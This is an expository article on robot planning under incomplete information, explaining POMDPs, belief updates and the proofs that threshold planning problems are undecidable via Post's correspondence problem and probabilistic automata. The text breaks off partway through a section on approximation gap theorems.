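# Undecidability and intractability of robot planning under incomplete information

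## What problem does a robot solve when it plans with incomplete information?

Robot planning under incomplete information means choosing actions for a robot when those actions do not always work and its sensors show only part of its surroundings. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes a typical case, in which a robot uses a map to find its way around a large office building. When the robot tries to move, it sometimes stays put or goes too far, and its sensors sometimes mistake a corridor for a corner. After some wandering, the evidence may suggest that it is at a particular corner, but on either of two floors. The robot must then either do what suits its most likely position or take time to find out which floor it is on, for example by reading a sign.

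The standard mathematical model of this task is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Engineers use it for problems ranging from collision avoidance to medical treatment planning. Theorists have shown that for some natural goals, no algorithm can tell for every POMDP whether a good enough plan exists. For many other goals, an algorithm exists but may take too long to be practical.

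### The model

Take a small robot that has to find its charging dock. It stands in one of two corridors, A and B, which look much alike. Corridor A ends at the dock and corridor B ends at a flight of stairs. The robot has three actions:

- *Look* leaves the robot where it is and returns a sensor reading, "A" or "B", which is right 80% of the time.
- *Cross* takes it through a door to the other corridor. This works 90% of the time and otherwise leaves the robot where it was.
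- *Drive* takes it to the end of its corridor, which always works and ends the run.

Docking earns 10 points, falling down the stairs costs 100, and each look or crossing costs 1.

If the robot could always see which corridor it was in, this would be a Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which actions can have uncertain outcomes but the agent always sees the current state. An MDP consists of a finite set S of states (here A, B, dock and stairs), a finite set of actions, a transition function T and a reward function R. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, so T(B, cross, A) = 0.9 and T(B, cross, B) = 0.1. R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s. The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011) point out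 in *Decision-Theoretic Planning* that this is a property of the model rather than of the world. If a low battery makes the wheels slip, the modeller can restore the assumption by including the battery level in the state, though this increases the number of states.

With perfect sight the corridor robot needs only a two-line table: in A, drive; in B, cross.

A POMDP is an MDP whose state is hidden. It adds a finite set of observations and an observation function O, where O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′. For the corridor robot, O(A, look, "A") = 0.8 and O(A, look, "B") = 0.2, and the other two actions return a blank. Papers define observations in different ways. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, by Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011), uses a model in which each state produces one fixed observation.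 They note that this model is no less general, because a model with noisy observations can be converted into one of theirs with only a polynomial increase in size.

An MDP is the special case in which the robot observes the state itself. At the other extreme, the robot always receives the same observation, so its plan is a fixed sequence of actions.

A POMDP treats information-gathering actions like any other actions. Boutilier and colleagues show why with an office robot that fetches mail. In the mailroom, its "check mail" action detects waiting mail with probability 0.92 and gives a false alarm with probability 0.05. Anywhere else, the reading is always "no mail". Driving to the mailroom therefore both moves the robot and makes a useful reading possible, and a planner has to weigh both effects at once.

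### Histories and beliefs

The latest sensor reading does not settle what the corridor robot should do. A reading of "A" that follows another "A" is decent evidence for corridor A, while an "A" that follows a "B" leaves the robot exactly as uncertain as it was at the start. A robot that reacts only to its latest reading has to treat the two cases alike. For this reason a policy, in the general sense, is a rule that picks the next action from the whole history of actions and observations. (Other authors write "strategy", "scheduler" or "controller" for the same thing.)

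Histories get longer with every step, which makes them awkward to plan with. The usual remedy is to replace the history with a belief: a probability distribution over the hidden states, given everything done and observed so far. Write b(s) for the probability of state s. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief b′:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

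The sum gives the probability that the action has taken the robot to state s′, before the observation is taken into account. The factor O(s′, a, o) weights each state by how likely the observation is there. Dividing by the overall probability of that observation makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the corridor robot starts with even odds, looks, and gets the reading "A". Looking moves nothing, so the sum is just the old belief, and

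b′(A) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.80.

A second look that also gives "A" starts from 0.80 instead of 0.50:

b′(A) = (0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.64 / 0.68 ≈ 0.94.

If the second reading is "B" instead, the robot's belief in A is 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.50. Moving tends to reduce the certainty that the robot gained by observing. If it crosses when its belief in A is 0.94, its belief in B is then only 0.85, because the crossing may have failed.

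A robot can also learn about its location from not seeing its goal. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a row of four cells, numbered from west to east, in which only the third, the goal, looks different from the rest. A move east or west succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the wrong way, and walls at the two ends stop the robot. The robot starts with a belief of one third in each of the other cells. After it moves east and does not see the goal, its belief in cells one, two and four is 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second move east, again without seeing the goal, it is 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74, which makes the eastern end by far the most likely location.

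The belief summarizes the history completely, so no further detail about past actions and observations would improve the robot's estimate of its state. (Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic.) The robot can therefore choose its actions from the belief alone without doing any worse. This turns the POMDP into an ordinary MDP, the "belief MDP", whose states are beliefs and where nothing is hidden. All of this assumes that T and O are correct. If the sensor is actually right only 60% of the time, the robot will still compute 0.94, which is incorrect.

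The trouble with the belief MDP is its size. Each "A" reading multiplies the corridor robot's odds in favor of A by four, and each "B" reading divides them by four. When the "A" readings lead by n, the belief in A is 4ⁿ / (4ⁿ + 1), which rises through 0.80, 0.94, 0.985 and 0.996 without ever reaching 1. The robot can therefore have infinitely many beliefs, even with only two hidden locations and one imperfect sensor. The belief support, which is the set of states with nonzero probability, is much coarser. In this example it stays {A, B} however many readings the robot takes, and a POMDP with finitely many states has only finitely many supports.

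Despite this infinity, the best policy sometimes needs only finite memory. In Kaelbling and colleagues' best-known example, an agent faces two doors, one of which hides a tiger. The agent can listen, and what it hears is right 85% of the time. The best long-run policy is to listen until the agent has heard the tiger on one side two more times than on the other, and then to open the opposite door. This requires only a small counter, so the policy is a finite-memory controller, meaning that it can run with a fixed, finite number of memory states. When listening was right only 65% of the time, the required lead rose from two to five. Kaelbling and colleagues knew of no way to use a problem's size to bound the memory its best controller would need.

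### Horizons and goals

Whether a policy is good depends on how long the robot runs and what its designers want. The horizon is the number of steps that count. When it is finite and fixed in advance, a policy's score is its expected total reward over those steps, and the best action can depend on how many remain. Suppose the corridor robot has one step left and assigns probability b to corridor A. Driving is worth 10b − 100(1 − b) = 110b − 100 points on average and looking is worth −1, so driving is better when b exceeds 0.9. One "A" reading raises b only to 0.80, so the robot needs a second, which raises b to 0.94 and makes driving worth about 3.5 points. With two steps left and b at 0.94, though, the robot does better to look a third time and drive only if the reading is "A" again, which is worth about 5.1 points.

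The value of each fixed plan is a straight line in b, since it is a weighted average of what the plan earns in A and what it earns in B. The best achievable value at each b is given by the highest of these lines, so its graph is a convex curve made of straight segments. Smallwood and Sondik (1973), in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*, proved that the optimal value has this shape, called piecewise linear and convex, for every finite horizon. This shape makes exact computation possible over an infinite space of beliefs, because an algorithm can store the lines instead of a value for each belief.

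Designers often do not know how long a robot will run, so they may model its task with an infinite horizon. The total reward may then have no limit. The usual fix is discounting, which multiplies a reward received t steps from now by γᵗ, for some fixed γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward 50 steps away counts for about half a percent of its original value. 1 − γ can be interpreted as the probability that the robot breaks down at each step. Discounting also makes the distant future negligible, so a long enough finite horizon gives nearly the right answer.

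Discounting may not suit the task. Falling down the stairs tomorrow is about as bad as falling down them now, and people who want to verify a robot mostly use goals without discounting. Under a reachability objective, the robot must reach a target state, no matter how many steps it takes. The reachability value is the highest probability of reaching the target that policies can attain or approach.

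The words "or approach" matter because the reachability value can be 1 even when no policy reaches the goal with probability 1. For example, the corridor robot can look until the readings for one corridor lead by n, then drive if A leads, or cross and start counting again if B leads. From even odds, this rule reaches the dock with probability 0.964 when n = 2 and 0.991 when n = 3. Larger n bring the probability arbitrarily close to 1, so the reachability value is 1. But no policy reaches the dock with probability exactly 1, because no finite series of readings rules out corridor B.

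A safety objective is the aim of never entering a set of bad states. It is the complement of reachability, because the probability of staying out of the bad states is 1 minus the probability of ever reaching them. The corridor robot can meet a safety objective with certainty by staying still, so useful specifications usually combine safety with reaching a target. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) uses "reach-avoid" objectives, which require the robot to get to the target without passing through a bad state.

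### Where the model came from

Control theorists and operations researchers built the POMDP model well before roboticists took it up. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) credits Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965), as is common. *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Monahan, 1982) gives a fuller history. It puts Shiryaev and Dynkin first among those who studied the control of random processes with incomplete state information, and credits Drake with the first explicit POMDP. Howard had pictured an MDP as a frog jumping between lily pads, and Monahan adapts this to POMDPs by adding fog to the pond, so that the frog is no longer sure which pad it is on.

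The early applications involved machines that wear out. An inspector examines a machine's products, infers its hidden condition, and decides whether to repair it. Smallwood and Sondik illustrated their finite-horizon algorithm with such an example, and Monahan credits Sondik as the first to address the computational difficulties. The 1998 paper by Kaelbling and colleagues brought these methods to artificial intelligence, where the model then became widely used.

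### What an algorithm can and cannot decide

A decision problem is a yes-or-no question asked about infinitely many inputs, such as "is this number prime?" The most important one for planning is the threshold problem: given a POMDP, written as finite tables of fractions, and a number p, is there a policy whose probability of success, or expected reward, is greater than p? An algorithm decides such a problem if it stops with the right answer on every input. If no algorithm does, the problem is undecidable.

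Undecidability is a property of the whole class of questions, and it means that no single method can answer all of them. The question about any one POMDP still has a definite answer, and people may well find it, as we did for the corridor robot with the arithmetic above.

The classic example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm decides it. If some algorithm H did, we could write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would halt when given its own text. D would then loop forever if H answers "halts" and stop if H answers "runs forever". When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H answers about it, so H is wrong whichever answer it gives and therefore cannot exist.

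The halting problem is still semi-decidable, which means that an algorithm can confirm every "yes" but may run forever when the answer is "no". The algorithm simply runs the program and answers "yes" if it halts.

Once one problem is known to be undecidable, others can be shown to be undecidable by reduction. A reduction is a mechanical translation that turns every instance of problem X into an instance of problem Y with the same answer. An algorithm for Y would then also solve X, so if X is undecidable, Y must be too. For example, no algorithm can decide whether a program ever prints the word "done". Any program can be altered by deleting its print commands and adding one at the very end that prints "done". The altered program prints the word exactly if the original halts, so an algorithm for this question would also decide whether programs halt. To show that robot planning is hard, one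 has to translate a hard problem into robot planning, not the other way around, by designing a world in which the robot's planning problem has the same answer as the hard problem.

For decidable problems the issue is cost, and theorists sort problems by how the cost grows with the length of the input:

- P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input's length.
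- NP contains those in which every "yes" has a certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, even if finding the certificate is hard.
- PSPACE contains those that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- EXPTIME (some authors write EXP) allows time that grows exponentially, like 2 to the power of a polynomial.
- NEXPTIME is the exponential counterpart of NP, with certificates that may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check.

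Each class contains the ones before it. A problem is hard for a class if everything in the class reduces to it in polynomial time, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Lusena and colleagues explain that an EXPTIME-hard problem is certainly intractable, because P provably differs from EXPTIME, while a PSPACE-hard problem is only apparently intractable, because nobody has proved that P differs from PSPACE. Few people expect P and PSPACE to be equal, though. Badings and colleagues note that finding the best policy for reachability or expected reward in an MDP, where the state is visible, takes only polynomial time.

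The length of the input depends on how the planning problem is described. A robot described by 30 yes-or-no features has about a billion states, so an algorithm that is polynomial in the number of states is exponential in the length of the description an engineer would write down. The same problem can therefore belong to different complexity classes depending on which description one counts.

### Finding, valuing and checking

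People who call robot planning "hard" or "impossible" may mean any of three tasks: finding a good policy, computing how good the best policy can be, or checking a policy that someone has already supplied. Each task has a different answer for the corridor robot. The reachability value of the dock is 1, a probability that policies can approach but not attain, and knowing this value does not tell an engineer which policy to use. An engineer who needs to find a policy that docks with probability above 0.99 can use one that counts to a lead of three. Checking a supplied policy that counts to two means calculating that it docks with probability 0.964.

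The last task is the easiest here because the rule is fixed, which leaves the robot nothing to choose. The robot and its corridors together form a system that changes only by chance, and solving two linear equations, one for each starting corridor, gives the figure. The same approach works for any finite-memory controller in a POMDP with finitely many states.

Lusena and colleagues observe that finding a near-optimal policy and evaluating it also gives a near-optimal value, so a proof that computing such a value is infeasible shows that finding and evaluating such a policy is infeasible too. A plan that works may also be too large to use. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, limit their study to plans of modest size because in some problems the only plans that work would take exponential space to write down. The undecidability theorem,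 which Fijalkow and colleagues trace to Madani, Hanks and Condon, concerns the best result any policy could achieve, with no limit on the policy's memory or the time it may take to reach the target.

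## Why can no algorithm decide whether a good enough plan exists?

Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*, proved that no algorithm can tell, for every planning problem, whether some plan is good enough. Their basic theorem concerns the threshold problem, which is to decide whether some plan gets a robot to a goal with probability greater than a threshold p. The input is the robot's states, actions and transition probabilities, a starting state, a set of goal states and p.

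They proved the same for infinite-horizon POMDPs under four other ways of scoring a policy: discounted total reward, undiscounted total reward, average reward per step, and the probability of never entering a set of bad states. Rintanen (2001), in *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards*, credits them with proving undecidability both for robots that observe nothing and for POMDPs in general.

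These problems all leave the number of steps open. If the robot has exactly 20 steps, it has only finitely many plans, so a computer can in principle try them all. That may take far too long, but the problem is decidable.

### A robot without sensors

The proof needs only robots that observe nothing, whose plans are fixed sequences of actions. Suppose the corridor robot has lost its sensor but knows that it starts in corridor B. The plan "cross, drive" takes it to the dock with probability 0.9. Crossing twice before driving lowers this to 0.18, because the robot usually crosses back, and crossing three times gives 0.756. With more crossings the probability approaches one half, so no plan does better than 0.9. The threshold problem is easy for this robot because the answer is "yes" for every p below 0.9 and "no" for the rest.

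Computer scientists had been studying the same kind of object since 1963, when Michael Rabin introduced the probabilistic automaton, a finite machine that reads a word letter by letter and moves by chance. It has a finite set of states, one of which is the starting state and some of which are "accepting", and a table of transition probabilities for each letter. The acceptance probability of a word w, written A(w), is the probability that the machine is in an accepting state when the word ends. The emptiness problem asks, for a given automaton and a threshold p, whether there is any word with A(w) > p. (The name comes from calling the set of such words the automaton's language and asking whether the language is empty.)

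*Undecidability Results for Probabilistic Automata* (Fijalkow, 2017) describes these automata as blind POMDPs. The letters are the actions and the word is the plan. A word ends, but a robot may go on acting forever, so we add an action, *stop*, that leads from every accepting state to the goal and from every other state to a dead end. The plan "w, then stop" then reaches the goal with probability A(w), and a plan that never stops never reaches it. Choosing among several words at random does not help, because the average of their probabilities can be above p only if at least one of them is.

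An algorithm that solved the threshold problem for all POMDPs would have to cope with blind robots too, so it would also solve the emptiness problem. What remains is to show that nothing solves the emptiness problem. (This route leaves open whether planning becomes decidable for robots whose sensors are good enough, as it does when the sensors show the full state.)

### Post's correspondence problem

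The proof starts from a tile puzzle that the logician Emil Post introduced in the 1940s. Each tile has one string of 0s and 1s on its top half and another on its bottom half, and the player has unlimited copies of every tile. The player wins by laying one or more tiles in a row so that the top halves, read from left to right, spell the same string as the bottom halves.

For example, a set could have two tiles, *a* with 1 on top and 11 below, and *b* with 11 on top and 1 below. Neither tile matches by itself, but *a* followed by *b* gives 111 on both halves.

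A slightly harder set has three tiles: 1 over 101, 10 over 00, and 011 over 11. Its shortest match uses four tiles, in the order first, third, second, third, and spells 101110011. Some sets clearly have no match, such as those in which every top string is longer than the string below it. But no algorithm can determine, for every set, whether a match exists.

No algorithm can solve the puzzle because its tiles can imitate a running computer program. The designer chooses them so that the bottom row spells out the successive states of the program's memory and stays one state ahead of the top row. To let the top row catch up, the player must lay tiles whose tops repeat the latest state, but the bottoms of those tiles spell the program's next state, so the bottom row is ahead again. A few special tiles let the top row close the gap, but they fit only once the program has halted. A match therefore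 exists exactly if the program halts, so an algorithm for the puzzle would solve the halting problem. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable* (Rote, 2024) gives the tiles for an arbitrary Turing machine.

### Turning a row of tiles into a probability

The next step is to build a probabilistic automaton whose letters are tiles and whose acceptance probability shows whether the row of tiles is a match. The automaton can turn each string into a probability, which is necessary because it has only finitely many states and so cannot store two long strings and compare them.

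A string of 0s and 1s with a point in front of it is a binary fraction. For example, 0.1 is a half, 0.11 is three quarters, and 0.111 is seven eighths. Fijalkow gives a three-state automaton that accepts each string with probability equal to its fraction. The automaton starts in an undecided state and flips a fair coin at every digit. On heads it stays undecided. On tails it moves permanently to an accepting state if the current digit is 1, or to a rejecting state if it is 0. The chance that it leaves the undecided state is 1/2 at the first digit, 1/4 at the second, 1/8 at the third, and so on, which are the values of the binary places. It therefore accepts 111 with probability 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 0.875.

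When the letters are tiles, the automaton processes a tile's whole string in one move. For a tile with 011 on top, an undecided automaton accepts with probability 3/8, rejects with probability 1/2 and stays undecided with probability 1/8. One such automaton reads the tops of the tiles and another reads the bottoms. For a row of tiles w, let t(w) be the probability that the first accepts and b(w) the probability that the second does.

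If the top and bottom strings are equal, so are t(w) and b(w). The converse can fail, because zeros at the end of a string do not change the fraction. For example, 1 and 10 are different strings, but the binary fractions 0.1 and 0.10 both equal one half. The usual fix is to write an extra 1 after every digit on every tile before building the automata. The strings 1 and 10 then become 11 and 1101, with values 0.75 and 0.8125. No string on the altered tiles ends in 0, so equal fractions now mean equal strings. The tiles *a* and *b* contain no zeros, so they don't need this change.

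### Detecting a match

The emptiness problem is to decide whether a probability is above a threshold, whereas a match means that two probabilities are equal. Two simple constructions convert this equality into a threshold condition.

First, combine the two automata into one that begins by flipping a fair coin. On heads it runs the top automaton. On tails it runs the bottom automaton with its verdicts swapped, so that it accepts where the original would not. Its acceptance probability is

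A(w) = ½ t(w) + ½ (1 − b(w)) = ½ + ½ (t(w) − b(w)),

which is exactly 1/2 when the two strings are equal. If they differ, A(w) may lie on either side of 1/2, so comparing it with 1/2 is not enough. Tile *b* alone gives 0.625 without being a match.

The second step builds a new automaton that runs two independent copies of the combined automaton on the same word and accepts if the first copy accepts and the second does not. Because the copies are independent, the new automaton accepts with probability A(w)(1 − A(w)). This product reaches its maximum of 1/4 only when A(w) = 1/2, so the new automaton accepts a row of tiles with probability 1/4 if the row is a match and with a lower probability if it is not.

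| Row | Top | Bottom | t | b | A | A(1 − A) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 1 | 11 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.234 |
| b | 11 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.234 |
| ab | 111 | 111 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| aab | 1111 | 11111 | 0.9375 | 0.96875 | 0.484 | 0.24976 |

The last row misses by one digit and scores about 0.0002 below 1/4. Longer near misses can score arbitrarily close to 1/4.

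The empty row is the one false positive. With no tiles, t and b are both 0, A is 1/2, and the row scores 1/4, but Post's puzzle does not count it as a solution. Rote notes that some published versions of the proof fail to exclude it. The problem is fixed by adding a new, non-accepting starting state that the automaton leaves at the first tile. For the robot, this means that stopping before laying a tile leads to the dead end.

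An algorithm that could tell whether any word scores at least 1/4 would now solve Post's problem, so no such algorithm exists.

### From "at least" to "more than"

The theorem concerns a probability greater than p, but the construction so far shows only that "at least p" is undecidable. Fijalkow derives the "more than" case by arguing that if "at least" and "exactly" are both undecidable, "more than" must be too. Rote points out that this inference is invalid. The automaton above is a counterexample because A(1 − A) never exceeds 1/4, so the answer to whether any word scores more than 1/4 is always "no", whatever the tiles.

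A valid repair, which Rote traces to Nasu and Honda, gives every word a bonus small enough to change the outcome only for exact matches. This works because the scores of words of a given length are all multiples of a known unit, so any word scoring below 1/4 is below it by at least that unit.

For the tiles *a* and *b*, whose longest string has two digits, the score of an n-tile row is always a multiple of ¼(1/16)ⁿ. A new automaton runs the old one with probability 1/2, enters a bonus state with probability 1/8, and fails otherwise. In the bonus state, it stays there after each tile with probability 1/16 and accepts if it is still there at the end. The old automaton now contributes half its former score, so the threshold becomes 1/8, and the bonus adds ⅛(1/16)ⁿ. For the match *ab*, the total is 0.125 + 0.0005, which is above 1/8. For the near miss *a*, the old part contributes 0.1172 and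 the bonus 0.0078, so the total is exactly 0.125, which reaches the threshold but does not exceed it.

So the new automaton accepts some word with probability greater than 1/8 if and only if the tiles have a match. Longer strings make the unit smaller but don't change the argument. Rote shows that the problem is undecidable for every fixed threshold strictly between 0 and 1.

An algorithm can translate any program into a set of tiles, the tiles into an automaton, and the automaton into a blind robot with one action per tile and one for stopping. The robot has a plan that beats the threshold if and only if the program halts. An algorithm that could always decide whether such a plan exists would therefore decide the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

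### Who proved it

In 1969, thirty years before the theorem about planning, Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda published the first proof that emptiness is undecidable. They also started from Post's problem, but reached the result through a long series of lemmas. Azaria Paz reproduced their proof in a 1971 monograph, and most later authors, including Fijalkow, credit the theorem to Paz. According to Rote, who reviewed the old literature, Paz did acknowledge Nasu and Honda in the bibliographical notes, though not very specifically.

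Volker Claus simplified the proof in a 1971 German textbook. Ten years later, Claus gave a second proof, which uses products of integer matrices and aims for automata with few states. Rote found that it had been practically forgotten.

The version with A(1 − A) comes from Gimbert and Oualhadj's *Probabilistic Automata on Finite words* (2010). They attributed its first half, the undecidability of "exactly 1/2", to a 1975 paper by Alberto Bertoni. Rote looked for the statement there and did not find it. Bertoni does build the combined automaton, but uses it to study whether acceptance probabilities can come arbitrarily close to 1/2.

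Anne Condon and Richard Lipton found a different proof in 1989 while studying interactive proofs, in which a verifier with little memory questions a powerful prover. They started from counter machines, simple computers whose only storage is two counters that they can raise, lower and test for zero. These machines can simulate any program, so their halting problem is undecidable. In their construction, the word is supposed to be a transcript of a run that halts, with each counter value written as a row of identical marks. The automaton must check that each row has the right length relative to the one before, but with finitely many states it cannot count arbitrarily long rows.

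It gets around this with a coin-flipping contest, an idea from Rūsiņš Freivalds. To compare rows of i and j marks, the first player flips one coin 2i times and another 2j times, while the opponent flips two coins i + j times each. A player scores if at least one of their coins comes up heads every time. The players have equal chances when i = j, but the first player has the advantage when the rows differ, because the coin for the shorter row needs fewer heads. For rows of 3 and 5 marks, the first player's chance is about 1.7% and the opponent's about 0.8%. Rote's version also checks the remainders on division by 12, which makes the advantage at least 2,048 to 1 whenever the rows differ. Most contests end without a score, so the automaton needs to read the same transcript a huge number of times before it can decide.

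In the tile proof, a good plan may beat the threshold by a margin too small to matter in practice. Condon and Lipton's proof separates good words from bad ones by a wide gap, so it also rules out approximation. Madani, Hanks and Condon wrote this proof out in detail in a longer 2003 article. Until then, a complete and legible proof was hard to find, and Rote reports that Blondel and Tsitsiklis complained in 2000 that there was none in print.

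### Other goals

It may seem surprising that discounting does not help, since it makes the distant future negligible. But the threshold problem depends on which side of a line the value falls, however close to the line it is. A small change to the blind robot shows how this works. Suppose that stopping in an accepting state earns 1 − p points and stopping anywhere else costs p points, with no other rewards. If the robot stops after a word w of n letters, its expected discounted reward is

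γⁿ (A(w) − p).

The factor γⁿ shrinks the reward but never changes its sign. A plan worth more than 0 therefore exists if and only if some word has an acceptance probability greater than p, and no algorithm can decide whether such a word exists. Cutting the horizon short may give an estimate of 0 with an error of up to a billionth, which does not show whether any plan is worth more than 0.

Average reward is simpler. Suppose the robot earns one point on every step after it stops in an accepting state, and nothing on any other step. Its expected long-run average reward is then A(w).

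Under a safety objective, a robot that never stops might stay safe forever. We can handle this case by treating 1 − γ as the probability of a breakdown at each step. Suppose that a robot that breaks down ends up parked safely with probability p and in a bad state with probability 1 − p, and that stopping is safe in accepting states and bad in all others. A robot that stops after the n letters of a word w then stays safe with probability p + γⁿ(A(w) − p). A robot that never stops is certain to break down eventually, so it stays safe with probability p. Again, a robot can stay safe with probability greater than p only if some word w has A(w) > p.

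### What a search can settle

The emptiness problem is semi-decidable, like the halting problem. All the transition probabilities are fractions, so a computer can calculate A(w) exactly for any word w. It can check the words in order of length and stop at the first one that scores above p, which it will find if one exists.

The same is true of a robot with sensors that has to reach a goal. If some policy succeeds with probability greater than p, it does so within some finite number of steps, and there are only finitely many plans for each number of steps. So if a good enough plan exists, a search through longer and longer plans will eventually find it, and an engineer can then check it.

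When no good plan exists, the search never ends. No second procedure can confirm every "no", because a computer could then decide the problem by running both side by side until one finished. A computer also cannot calculate, from a planning problem's description, a length beyond which searching is pointless, because it could then stop at that length and answer "no". So for any formula a computer can evaluate, some problems have a shortest good plan longer than the formula predicts from their size. Trying all plans of up to a million steps without success does not, in general, rule out a longer plan that works.

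In many individual cases, there is a proof that no plan is good enough. For example, a line of algebra shows that the blind corridor robot cannot beat 0.9. But undecidability rules out a proof method that covers all such cases. For any list of axioms that a computer can work with and that imply only true statements, there is a blind robot for which no plan beats the threshold, but the axioms are not enough to prove it. Otherwise, a computer could settle every case by searching at the same time for a plan that beats the threshold and a proof that none does.

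For safety objectives, a search can confirm some of the negative answers instead. If the best achievable probability of staying safe forever is below p, then there is some finite number of steps for which the best achievable probability of staying safe is also below p. A computer that checks larger and larger numbers of steps will eventually find one.

### How small the undecidable cases are

The robots in these proofs get larger as the programs behind them do, which might suggest that undecidability only affects enormous planning problems. Rote, in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness Is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*, showed in 2025 that it does not. This paper constructs a single automaton with 7 states and 6 letters for which emptiness is undecidable at the threshold 1/7. The states, the letters and all the transition probabilities are fixed. Only the starting distribution varies.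 (The abstract gives the number of letters as 5, but the theorem and its proof give 6.)

In planning terms, there is one small world with a fixed set of actions where no algorithm can tell from the robot's initial belief whether a good enough plan exists. To turn the automaton into a robot with a goal, we only need to add the stop action, the goal and the dead end.

Even a world this small allows infinitely many different problems, because the initial belief consists of seven fractions, and fractions can have any number of digits. The construction uses a set of seven tiles, found by Yuri Matiyasevich and Géraud Sénizergues, in which every match has to begin with the same tile. Vesa Halava, Tero Harju and Mika Hirvensalo had noticed that the other six tiles can stay the same for all inputs, so that only the first tile varies. Since the first tile is always the same one in a given problem,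 Rote applies it in advance and uses the resulting distribution over states as the starting distribution. The other six tiles become the six letters. In a survey the year before, Rote had already built a fixed automaton in a similar way, using a universal Turing machine, but it needed 11 states and 53 letters.

Every transition probability in the seven-state automaton is greater than zero, so each action can take the robot from any state to any other. The robot's belief support, the set of states it might be in, therefore always contains all seven states and cannot help it choose an action. The right choice depends on the exact probabilities.

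The problem also remains undecidable with few actions. Rote proves this for automata with only two letters and 28 states, again with everything fixed except the starting distribution. The probabilities can be simple too. The version of Condon and Lipton's theorem proved in Rote's survey uses two letters and only the transition probabilities 0, 1/2 and 1, though it needs a very large number of states. Gimbert and Oualhadj proved that emptiness is undecidable even for automata with two probabilistic transitions, though it is decidable for automata with only one.

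Claus showed in 1981 that emptiness is decidable for automata with two states. Rote reduced the number of states needed to prove undecidability from seven to six by letting each state carry a fractional payoff instead of a plain yes or no, but left the cases of three, four and five states open. This method seems to need at least six numbers to track two strings and test whether they are equal, so an undecidability proof for five states or fewer would probably need a different idea.

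## Can the best achievable result at least be approximated?

The proof that planning is undecidable depends on small differences in score, since a near miss in the tile puzzle can score within a billionth of the threshold. Few engineers need that much precision, and most would be content with an algorithm that takes a POMDP and a permitted error, such as 0.01, and returns a number within that error of the best achievable result.

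An algorithm can approximate the best achievable result for discounted reward and for staying safe forever, but not for reaching a target with no time limit, even if the permitted error is 0.49.

### A machine that amplifies small advantages

The value of a probabilistic automaton A, written val(A), is the highest acceptance probability that its words attain or approach. It equals the reachability value of the blind robot built from A. Fijalkow proves that no algorithm can answer "yes" whenever val(A) = 1 and "no" whenever val(A) ≤ 1/2, even if it may give either answer or run forever when the value is in between.

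The proof uses a machine that Gimbert and Oualhadj designed in 2010. It has five states (start, left, right, accept and reject), two letters (*check* and *sim*), and a fixed number x between 0 and 1.

- *Check* takes the machine from start to left or right with equal probability. It takes the machine from left to accept and from right to reject, where it stays for good.
- *Sim* leaves a machine on the left where it is with probability x and otherwise returns it to start. On the right, the machine stays with probability 1 − x and otherwise returns to start. At start, *sim* does nothing.

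The writer must fix the word in advance, without seeing where the machine is. The word "check, check" gives even odds. To do better, the writer can put n *sims* after each *check*. At the end of such a round, the machine is still on the left with probability p = xⁿ/2 and on the right with probability q = (1 − x)ⁿ/2. Otherwise it is back at start, and the next *check* begins a new round.

For x = 0.6 and n = 10, p is about 0.0030 and q about 0.00005. About 99.7% of rounds decide nothing, but these cost nothing either, because the machine simply tries again. Among the rounds that do decide something, the left side wins 58 times as often as the right. A word with N rounds has acceptance probability

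p/(p + q) · (1 − (1 − p − q)ᴺ⁻¹).

The exponent is N − 1 because no *check* follows the last round to register its result. The fraction is the left side's share of the decided rounds, and the other factor is the chance that some round is decided at all. Fijalkow sets N = 2ⁿ, which gives these values:

| *Sims* per round | Rounds | Acceptance, x = 0.6 | Acceptance, x = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
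| 2 | 4 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.94 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.9997 | 0.32 |

For any x above 1/2, the acceptance probability tends to 1 as n grows, so the machine's value is 1. If x is 1/2 or less, the right side wins at least as many rounds as the left, however the *sims* are spaced, so no word is accepted with probability above 1/2. The value therefore jumps from 1/2 to 1 as x passes 1/2. Measuring x as 0.500, correct to three decimal places, is not enough to determine whether the value is 1/2 or 1.

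### From the machine to the gap theorem

The proof of the theorem substitutes a simulation of another automaton A for the letter *sim*. Between checks, the plan now spells out a word w for A, followed by a letter *end*. On the left, the new machine B stays where it is with probability A(w) and otherwise returns to start. On the right, it stays with probability 1 − A(w). The acceptance probability A(w) replaces x.

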